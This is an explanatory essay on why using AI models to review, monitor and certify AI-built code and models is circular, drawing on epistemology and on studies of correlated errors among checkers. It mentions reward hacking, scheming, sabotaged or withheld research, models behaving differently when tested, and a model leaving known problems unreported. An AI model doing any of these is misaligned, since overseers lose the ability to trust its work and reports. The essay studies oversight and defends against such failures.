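# The circularity of relying on AI tools to explain and verify AI-built systems

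## What it means for AI to explain and check AI

AI companies now use AI models to write much of the code for new AI models, and other AI models to explain and check the result. Where people cannot check the work themselves, this is circular, because anyone who doubts that AI systems are reliable has to settle the doubt with evidence from AI systems. Philosophers have studied a similar circle in perception, since nobody can test eyesight without at some point looking at something. Computer scientists have found ways for a weak checker to verify the work of a much more powerful machine, and logicians have proved limits on what a formal system can establish about itself. All of this work bears on how far people can rely on AI to explain and check AI.

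Suppose a company is preparing to train a new model. A language model writes several thousand lines of training code, including the part that scores the new model's answers and so determines which behaviour is rewarded. A second model reviews the code and recommends accepting it after two small changes. A third model condenses the thirty-page review to half a page, which an engineer reads before approving the code. She cannot follow the code or the full review, and she cannot tell how the third model chose what to include in the summary. If the scoring code mistakenly gives full marks to answers that merely look complete, the new model will learn to produce such answers. The engineer may discover this from the model's behaviour months later, if at all.

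She may still have some evidence to support her approval. The reviewing model may have caught most of the errors that her colleagues planted in earlier code, or she may know only that nobody has noticed a failure so far, which is much weaker evidence. Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, wrote an essay in 2025 on automating alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. He uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that this research is safe or good. The engineer in the example still has a veto, but she has nothing to base it on, and her company has come close to hand-off without anyone deciding on it.

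### Explaining, judging and certifying

An AI tool can do three different jobs for the engineer, and what she has to take on trust depends on the job.

An AI tool can explain a system by describing, in words the reader understands, how the code works or why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models before the end of 2025, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer. A reader can check whether an explanation is clear and whether it contradicts itself. But an explanation could pass both checks and still describe the wrong mechanism, so the reader has to trust that it describes what really happened inside the system and leaves out nothing important.

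AI can judge work, which means examining it and returning a verdict or a score. Transformer mentions models that monitor the written reasoning of other models, models that look for attempted misuse, and "alignment auditing" agents at Anthropic that design tests for new models and run open-ended investigations of them. A verdict requires less from the engineer than an explanation does, because she need not understand the work. But she has to rely on the judge to be competent and careful, and to have applied the standard she had in mind.

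An AI model can also certify its work, which means delivering it with evidence that a simple procedure can check. Suppose a routine in the training code divides the data among many machines and must never send the same example to two of them. The model that writes the routine could also write a formal proof that this never happens, in a language that a small proof-checking program can read. The engineer then doesn't need to trust the model, because the program rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. She still has to trust the program and the computer it runs on, and trust that the proved statement is the one she cares about. A proof about duplicated data, for example, doesn't show whether the scoring code rewards good answers.

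In the example, the second model's review is a judgment, and the half page is an explanation of that judgment. The engineer has no certificate for any part of the code.

### Producing an answer and checking one

A verifier is a person, program or AI model that judges whether a piece of work meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the work must achieve. A verifier can sometimes be much less capable than the person or system that produced the work, because checking an answer can take far less effort than finding it.

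Sudoku shows how much easier it can be to check a solution than to find one. The specification is to keep the printed digits and fill the other cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 cells empty, and there are 9⁵¹ ways to put digits in them, about 4.6 × 10⁴⁸. Good solvers avoid nearly all of that search by reasoning, but a hard puzzle can still take an hour. A patient child can check a finished grid by reading the 9 cells in each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes, which makes 243 cell readings, and comparing the printed digits. Complexity theorists use the name NP for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most of them expect that some of these problems have no quick method of solution.

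Who filled in the grid, and why, makes no difference to the check. The grid contains everything the verifier needs to tell whether the solution is correct, even if a cheat got it right or an honest friend made a mistake.

The claim that a new AI model is safe to release is hard to verify. People do not agree on a specification of safety, so two careful verifiers may test for different things. The claim also covers every situation the model will meet after release, while testers see only a sample. One dangerous action refutes the claim, but a clean record only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean tests therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model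 handling 100 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times daily. Even this bound assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. *Transformer* raises the possibility that models which detect a test could learn to show only the reasoning that evaluators would approve.

The safety claim also lacks ready ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of both the system being judged and its verifier. Weather forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the next day's weather, and they improve by doing so. Ground truth for a judgment that a model is safe comes only after release, if at all, and it may be the harm the judgment was meant to prevent.

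Most AI development work is harder to check than a sudoku and easier to check than a safety claim. Carlsmith places tasks that aim to raise a measured number among the easiest to evaluate. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but humanity has a decent record at it, and he thinks much alignment research belongs in this category. Conceptual research is hardest because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. People already disagree about which alignment research is good, and about whether checking such research is easier than doing it.

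When people cannot judge a piece of work directly, they usually look at where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. His example is a string theory textbook by a group of professors, where the question is whether the book is accurate. A physicist can evaluate the output by examining the equations. A reader with no physics can still evaluate the process, and has grounds for trusting the book if she knows something about how professors come to write textbooks. Human colleagues use both kinds of evidence to judge each other's work, and a researcher often has good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI model, in which case people would have to rely more on inspecting the output, which they found difficult in the first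 place.

He describes two ways in which evaluation can fail even when the model has no hidden plan. In "reward hacking", a model cheats to earn a good evaluation, for instance by getting around the tests on a piece of code. In "cluelessness", the evaluators cannot judge the output. A further danger is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. It might sabotage the research it produces or hold back its best work. Evidence about the process would then matter most, but it would be hardest to trust because the model would have a motive to fake it.

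Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise AI work that the judge could not evaluate unaided. In a simple version, a reviewing model shows an engineer one line of the training code and an input for which that line gives the wrong score. She can run the input to confirm the fault, even though she could not have found it herself. The method helps less when the model reports no faults, because she then has nothing to run and must trust that it checked thoroughly.

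### Checking at AI companies in 2026

The engineer is invented, but AI companies now describe a position close to hers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its Claude models wrote more of the code. Anthropic called this a case of Amdahl's law, the observation that speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. Suppose that writing a change takes four days and reviewing it takes one. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the total falls from 5 days to 1.4, of which review takes one. Speeding up review would now save the most time, and the obvious way to do that is to have a model do the review too.

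Reading has become a bottleneck outside engineering too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published in October, found that by August interactive AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible and by monitoring it in bulk.

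Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, gives the first results of its prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a model at AL3 performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic rated none of it AL5.

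Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so readers must rely on Claude models' ratings to learn how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The figures still have some value. If the rating models consistently overstate AI's role, the error would distort the 26% more than the direction of change since February. People could also rate a random sample of the same records and compare the results. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics of this kind.

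People do little of the checking, according to the oversight figures that accompanied the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action first and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. Business Today puts the flagging rate at one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. On those numbers, roughly one transcript in every one to two million reaches a human. Reviewers can learn from the 50 cases how often the filters raise a false alarm. To learn how often the filters miss something, they would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that no filter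 flagged and be able to recognise a problem when they saw one.

Outside scrutiny has begun, but it is limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks on data from inside Anthropic and published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR cautioned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for messier ones. If so, progress has been fastest on work that is easy to check, and the estimate can't be used to judge progress on work that is hard to grade. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence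 that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so the public has to take much of this human assessment on trust too.

There is not yet an agreed test of whether an AI model is fit to do safety research. When Transformer asked alignment researchers in 2026, they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do alignment research independently, and of no consensus on what "good enough" would mean. Existing trustworthiness benchmarks, such as TrustLLM, mostly cover issues like privacy, stereotyping and misinformation. A test for safety research would have to establish whether a model reliably admits uncertainty and resists cutting corners on hard problems. Its designers would first have to decide whether to look mainly for flattery and invented facts or for deception and scheming. Scoring would also be difficult because alignment research has few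 clear correct answers. Transformer asked some researchers rather than surveying the field, and companies may have private tests, but outsiders have no grounds for confidence in those tests until they can examine them.

Companies are thus adding AI checkers to AI work without a settled way to tell whether the checkers are fit for the job. An extra check sometimes clearly helps. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 caught it leaving glaring problems in its work unmentioned, and that it identified them at once when asked directly. The model could detect the problems but had either not checked for them or not reported them, so a second pass, even by the same model, produced new information. But if the model that wrote the engineer's scoring code and the model that reviewed it both misunderstand what a good answer is, the second will approve the first one's mistake, and a third and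 a fourth may do the same. The engineer would then receive three favourable reports, just as she would if the code were sound. The question is when another AI check gives her more reason to trust the code, and when it only replaces an unchecked assumption about the code with one about the checker.

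## Circular support, endless regress and where trust can stop

The engineer could ask a fourth model to assess the second model's review, but she would then need a reason to trust the fourth. The verifier regress is the series that arises when each verifier needs another verifier to vouch for it. The Pyrrhonian sceptics of antiquity raised the same difficulty about belief in general. For a chain of AI verifiers, the argument runs as follows:

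1. The engineer may rely on a verifier's verdict only if she already has a reason to think that verifier reliable.
2. She cannot assess the verifier's work herself, so her reason must come from the verdict of another verifier.
3. By premise 1, she may rely on that other verdict only if she already has a reason to think the other verifier reliable, and by premise 2 this reason must come from yet another verdict.

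A chain of verifiers, each supporting the one before it, can go on forever, return to a verifier already in it, or stop at one that nothing supports. These are the only possibilities, because a chain that never stops either repeats a verifier or doesn't. If none of them gives a user a reason for trust, she has no reason to rely on any verifier in the chain.

Infinitists accept the endless series. Peter Klein, the best-known recent infinitist, holds that a belief can be justified if another, different reason is always available, and that its justification grows as a person gives more of the reasons. A company applying this view would need a new verifier whenever someone questioned the last one. It has only a handful of models, many with overlapping training data, so it would soon be reusing them. Even with an unlimited supply, each verdict would always depend on the next verifier being reliable.

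Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another as parts of a system rather than in a line. On their view, the review, a second model's agreement and the reviewer's past scores could together justify the engineer's trust. But models that share a mistaken standard for good answers will also agree with one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports James Van Cleve's objection that a coherentist may come to believe a source is reliable through exactly the same steps as a circular argument. The only difference is that the premises and conclusion become knowledge at the same time.

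Foundationalists think the series can stop because some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) defended stopping by arguing against the general form of premise 1. If seeing a tree in good light justifies the belief that a tree is there only when one is also justified in thinking that such beliefs are generally true, then the same requirement applies to this enlarged set of conditions, and to every larger set. At some point, a set of conditions must justify a belief without a further justified belief that such conditions are reliable, and Alston asked why that point should not come at the start.

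People have little choice about stopping at perception. Alston later argued that nobody can suspend all belief, and that people would find it extremely difficult to give up their established ways of forming beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument shows that trusting perception is practical but gives no evidence that perception is accurate. Even the practical argument does not apply to an AI reviewer, because a company can go back to slower human review or postpone a release. A foundationalist would do better to stop at something people can establish for themselves, such as a calculation they can repeat or a program that visibly crashes. Premise 2 is false for the parts of the work that can be checked this way.

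### Vouching for a source with its own evidence

Alston's paper is mainly about the circular ending. He asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way is to collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But checking a belief, such as that a goldfinch is outside the kitchen window, requires someone to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, since someone has to look at the photograph. Even if 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true, whoever checked them relied on perception throughout.

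This argument has what Alston called epistemic circularity, which means supporting the reliability of a source with evidence that counts only if a source of that kind is reliable. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is already taking perception to be reliable in practice. The argument is not logically circular, because the reliability of perception is not one of its premises. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability draws premises from that source. AI judgment is basic in practice for work that only AI systems can assess, but not in general, because people can compare the marks a model gives to school arithmetic with the right answers.

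Jonathan Vogel published the standard example of a suspicious circle in 2000. Barnett (2013) retells it over ten days in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she would have compiled the same perfect record from a gauge with a stuck needle.

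Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and her inductive reasoning are all reliable, so a reliabilist seems bound to approve every step. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* shows that blaming the induction would not help, because the problem also arises without it. If Roxanne knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was always right.

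Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism. Any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable also lets them use that knowledge to establish its reliability. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. A stricter theory could require them to know first that the source is reliable. But they can learn that only by confirming that some of its outputs are true, which requires a source they already know to be reliable. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Knowledge of reliability therefore looks either too easy or impossible to get, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

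A company would repeat Roxanne's procedure if it let a model check its own grading. Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct and 300 only look complete, and gives them all full marks. The company then shows the model each answer with its mark and asks whether the mark was right. The model reverses 20 marks and upholds 980, so the company reports that its grader is 98% accurate, when the true figure is 70%. The second pass used the same standard as the first, so it measured how consistently the model applies that standard.

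Consistency is still some evidence of reliability. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if eyesight failed at random, people would notice, because their visual beliefs would constantly contradict one another, whereas a systematic failure would produce no such contradictions. A second pass can therefore expose occasional lapses, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5.

One of Barnett's examples shows how little a source's testimony about itself can establish. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, and fools say yes half the time. If Raymond began by thinking the three equally likely, a yes raises the probability of a knight from 1/3 to 1/(1 + 1 + ½), or 2/5. Ten yeses in a row would all but rule out a fool but leave the probability of a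 knight just under 1/2, because knights and knaves give the same answer every time. Asking a model many times whether its work is sound has the same limit if a systematically mistaken model would answer as a sound one does.

### When circularity does no harm

Anyone who rejects every epistemically circular argument may also have to reject the case for perception's reliability, so some philosophers argue that some circular arguments are harmless. Alston thought the track-record argument could justify its conclusion. Suppose a person is justified in believing what her senses present to her as long as she has no strong reason against it. She then needs no prior justification for believing that her senses are reliable. She can be justified in believing each premise, and can justifiably infer the conclusion by induction. Reliabilists agree that the argument can justify its conclusion, provided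 perception is in fact reliable.

That proviso makes the defence nearly useless for choosing between sources. Alston admitted in a later book that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that too. A person deciding whether to adopt an AI reviewer wants to know which reviewers are reliable, but any reviewer, good or bad, might pass a test that assumes the reviewer is reliable.

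Michael Bergmann proposed in 2004 that circularity is malignant if the person already doubts the source of the beliefs, and benign otherwise. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone doubts his colour vision, or has considered the matter and suspended judgment. Either way, he loses his justification for everything he believes about colours, so he cannot use those beliefs to restore his trust in his vision. Someone with no such doubt still has justified beliefs about colours and can reason from them. Roxanne's case poses a difficulty for this proposal, because she doesn't doubt her gauge and still seems to gain nothing from her ten days of reading it.

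Barnett thinks Roxanne went wrong earlier, on the first day, when she trusted an untested gauge at all. If she were entitled to believe that the tank was full, and could see that the gauge read "full", she could hardly remain undecided about whether the reading was right. On this view, using a source to confirm its own reliability is a special case of trusting a source whose reliability is in question. The engineer likewise goes wrong as soon as she relies on an untested reviewer, even if no model ever grades itself.

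In any case, AI verifiers fall on the doubtful side of Bergmann's line. Models have passed over faults they could detect, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites findings that replacing the AI judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, and that a judge gives a candidate higher marks when the candidate's mistakes resemble its own. Anyone who knows this has a specific reason to question an AI verdict, whereas people ordinarily have no such reason to doubt that they see a tree in daylight. The doubt doesn't extend to every task, since a model that overrates plausible essays may be perfectly dependable at finding syntax errors. More verdicts of the same kind cannot remove the doubt, but independent evidence can, and experimental scientists have long had to find such evidence for their instruments.

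### Calibration and cases with known results

The sociologist Harry Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985) describes such a circle in physics. Around 1970 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could tell which detectors worked, and they needed a working detector to find out. Collins named this the experimenters' regress and argued that experiment alone could not end it, so scientists also relied on social judgments about whose work to believe.

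Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied in the 1990s that scientists can calibrate an instrument on cases with known results. Experimenters sent pulses of known energy into the bars and checked whether their equipment registered them. Weber's method of analysing the data picked up these pulses less well than his critics' method, which gave physicists a reason to side with the critics. Collins answered that calibration assumes the artificial pulse affects the bar much as a real wave would. Physicists had to make that assumption, though they could defend it from what they knew about metal bars and gravity.

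Planted faults let people calibrate an AI reviewer in the same way. If they hide 100 faults in code and the reviewer finds 95, they can measure its detection rate without relying on its own account, because they know where the faults are. To apply that rate to other code, they have to assume that natural faults resemble the planted ones and that the reviewer checks code as thoroughly when nobody is testing it.

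Calibration is much weaker when nobody has known results at the level of difficulty that matters. People can sometimes create such results. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of a number she could never have factored herself. Similarly, researchers can train a hidden fault into a model and see whether an auditing model finds it. This test measures how well the auditor finds the kinds of faults people think to plant. If the auditor reports something that nobody planted and nobody can assess, the researchers cannot tell whether it is a discovery or a false alarm.

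Without manufactured cases, a company has to extrapolate from easier work. It can test the extrapolation up to a point, for example by using a reviewer's accuracy on easy problems to predict its accuracy on hard ones, then checking the prediction where people know the answers. A steady trend over several levels of difficulty gives some reason to expect the trend to continue at the next level. But it gives little protection against a verifier that becomes less careful or less honest when it detects that nobody can check its work.

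### Whether a finite chain can support itself

In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Mahran argues that a chain of evaluators can lack grounding even when it is finite. Mahran starts from the premise that an evaluator cannot respond differently to two inputs it cannot tell apart. Inputs that an evaluator cannot tell apart form a cell, and its cells make up its partition. One evaluator is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

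In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are solutions to problems. Each has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible inputs. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution, so it always accepts flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. A judge that also reads the reasoning can tell all twenty apart. Mahran argues that only a sharper judge could certify that a judge draws every distinction that matters, and the sharper judge's own adequacy would be just as uncertain.

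The chain need not be infinite. Each sharper judge sorts the inputs into at least one more cell, so a chain that starts with ten cells can take at most ten steps before it separates all twenty inputs. For Mahran, the difficulty is that no member of the chain can establish that the chain has reached the top. A stronger judge can show a weaker one that it separates two inputs the weaker one cannot tell apart, but the weaker judge still cannot learn whether the stronger one's answers about those inputs are right.

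Some of the theory's assumptions are unrealistic, but its limits all make certification harder, so they don't undermine the argument against the chain. Mahran assumes that a reply depends only on what the agent perceives of the current input, which leaves out agents that remember earlier questions. His main test asks the agent to return something the evaluator cannot distinguish from the input it sent. An agent that gives random replies can pass by luck, though Mahran shows that if it cannot tell two inputs apart, it passes on both with probability at most 1/4, or 4⁻ᵐ if the evaluator tries each of them *m* times. Passing proves that the agent draws all the evaluator's distinctions only if the evaluator tries every possible input, which Mahran concedes is infeasible. Even then the agent may be incompetent, since a program that copies its input will pass.

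A more doubtful premise is that any standard for judging evaluators would itself be some agent's partition. If the engineer's training program crashes, it crashes regardless of what any evaluator can distinguish. Someone has to perceive the crash, as someone had to look at Alston's photograph, and in that sense Mahran is right that agents establish the facts. But the chain then rests on a person seeing a plain event, and ordinary experiments have no firmer grounding. Mahran says he is sceptical only about what agents can establish, not about whether there are facts. Applied consistently, his argument would count against every laboratory result as much as against AI verifiers.

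The argument also assumes that the weaker judge sees its inputs one at a time. Mahran notes that presenting two inputs together creates a third, and his theory does not limit what the judge can see in it. A stronger model might therefore set a flawed proof beside a corrected one and mark the line where they differ. A judge that could not tell the proofs apart before may then see the difference and confirm for itself that the line is wrong. The conclusion therefore holds best for chains in which verifiers pass on only their verdicts and nobody checks any verdict against ground truth. Mahran reports no experiments, and unlike some writers, he does not claim that the regress follows from computability theory.

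### Checks that could have failed

Titelbaum's diagnosis of the gauge case also applies to AI checks. He starts from the old idea that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. In one of his stories, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the king still hasn't learned whether the jester is a ladies' man, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

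Titelbaum calls this kind of procedure a no-lose investigation and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts without justification for believing the claim. She knows in advance that the investigation will not justify her in believing the claim is false, and that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification must rule out such investigations, apart from special cases such as those involving memory loss.

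A stronger criterion is more useful for AI verifiers. **A check supports trust only if it could have failed, and would probably have failed, had the system or the checker been bad.** Probability theory shows why the second half matters:

odds that the code is sound after a pass = odds before × P(pass if sound) / P(pass if faulty)

If faulty code would pass as often as sound code, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Strictly, any fraction above 1 gives some support, so "probably" sets a practical threshold for support worth having.

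Suppose the engineer thinks her code is as likely to be faulty as sound. A competent reviewer would pass 95% of sound code and 10% of faulty code, so a pass would multiply the odds that her code is sound by 9.5 and make her about 90% confident. But she also thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer passes everything. Sound code then passes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96, and faulty code with probability 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 3.4 and makes her 77% confident. Even if a competent reviewer never made a mistake, her doubt about whether she has one would cap the factor at 1/0.2 = 5 and her confidence at 83%.

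She can raise the ceiling on her confidence by testing the reviewer. If a colleague plants ten faults and the reviewer finds nine, it does not pass everything, and her confidence after a pass returns to about 90%, provided the reviewer treats real code the same way it treated the test. The test also meets the criterion, since a useless reviewer would have found none of the faults. She doesn't need another model to check the result, because the colleague knows which faults she planted.

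Applying the criterion requires knowing something about how a bad system or checker would behave, and people may get this wrong. They may picture a careless reviewer when the real danger is one that shares the author's misunderstanding. The engineer can at least test for the failure she has in mind. She can ask a colleague to alter a copy of the training code so that it rewards answers for merely looking complete, then run the same three models on it without labelling it as a test. If all three reports are favourable again, the original reports gave her little or no reason to think her code was free of that fault.

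## Independent checkers and shared blind spots

The engineer's three favourable reports are stronger evidence than one only if the models sometimes miss different faults. Two checkers are statistically independent if learning that one has missed a fault doesn't change the probability that the other misses it: P(B misses | A misses) = P(B misses). Both probabilities cover faulty systems only. If sound systems were included, even excellent checkers would look dependent, since they all pass sound systems and reject faulty ones.

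Checkers are independent only to the extent that their errors are unrelated, and using separate checkers does not guarantee this. Three prompts sent to one model may produce three verdicts that rest on the same misunderstanding. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Checkers also become less independent when they read one another's work, as when an agent that analyses other agents adopts their view of events. The model that summarised the engineer's review was unlikely to report a fault that the review left out.

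Even checkers with nothing in common can miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are so easy that no checker misses them, and each checker has a 40% chance of missing any hard fault. Each checker then misses 20% of all faults. Two checkers both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of all faults, twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

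### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 systems contain a flaw, and each checker misses a flaw 20% of the time but always passes sound systems. On average, a single checker passes 40 of the flawed systems and all 800 sound ones, so a system that passes one check has a 40/840, or 4.8%, chance of being flawed. Three independent checkers all miss a flaw with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. On average, they pass only 1.6 of the 200 flawed systems, so a system that passes all three checks has a 1.6/801.6, or 0.2%, chance of being flawed.

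Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all the checkers share. One flaw in ten lies in the blind spot, and no checker finds it. Each checker still misses 20% of flaws overall, so it must miss one in nine of the others. Of the 200 flawed systems, 20 pass however many checkers examine them. Three checkers also pass 180 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.25 of the other 180. The chance of a flaw after three passes is therefore 20.25/820.25, or 2.5%. More checkers can remove only the 0.25, so the chance never falls below 20/820, or 2.4%.

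In general, let π be the prior chance of a flaw, *m* each checker's miss rate, *s* the share of flaws in the common blind spot, and *n* the number of checkers. Then:

P(all *n* miss a flaw) = *M* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*ⁿ, where *r* = (*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

P(flaw after *n* passes) = π*M* / (π*M* + 1 − π)

Setting *s* = 0 gives the independent case. As *n* grows, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero and *M* towards *s*.

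| Passes | Chance of a flaw, independent checkers | Chance of a flaw, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Any number | approaches 0 | stays above 2.4% |

Someone who assumed the three checks were independent would expect one in 500 systems that passed all three to have a flaw, when the true figure is about one in 40. An overall safety assessment can go wrong in the same way if it treats correlated evidence as independent.

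A miss rate measured on planted faults may also be too low when a model wrote the code, because a reviewer that resembles the author is likely to miss the same faults the author did.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system follows the majority. The calculated gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Some engineers also treated agreement between two versions as proof that an output was correct, so they didn't have to work out the right answer themselves. Neither majority voting nor comparing outputs protects against a mistake that the versions share.

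*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the experimenters ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

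Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their separate failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities didn't help, since the common faults turned up in programs from both. Four programs, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson thought that people make similar mistakes on the inherently hard parts of a problem. They cautioned that they had studied one small application, and said N-version programming might still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

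Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

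Many of the programs contained the same geometry error. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that would cover them. A reviewer who thought of the problem the same way would have approved the code.

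### Errors that language models share

The largest comparison of language models' mistakes suggests that models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong.

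Random choice is a weak baseline, because a well-designed wrong option attracts people too. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. But whatever the cause, someone relying on two checkers is equally exposed to the errors they both make.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. Even after allowing for such factors, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. They also used a strong model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers counted as correct when the key contained the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong.

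Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the effect on AI judges directly. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

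so that 0 means no more agreement than independent models of the same accuracy would show, and 1 means complete agreement. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Among 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This trend is a correlation measured on multiple-choice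 questions, mostly among models now well behind the leaders, so it may not have continued.

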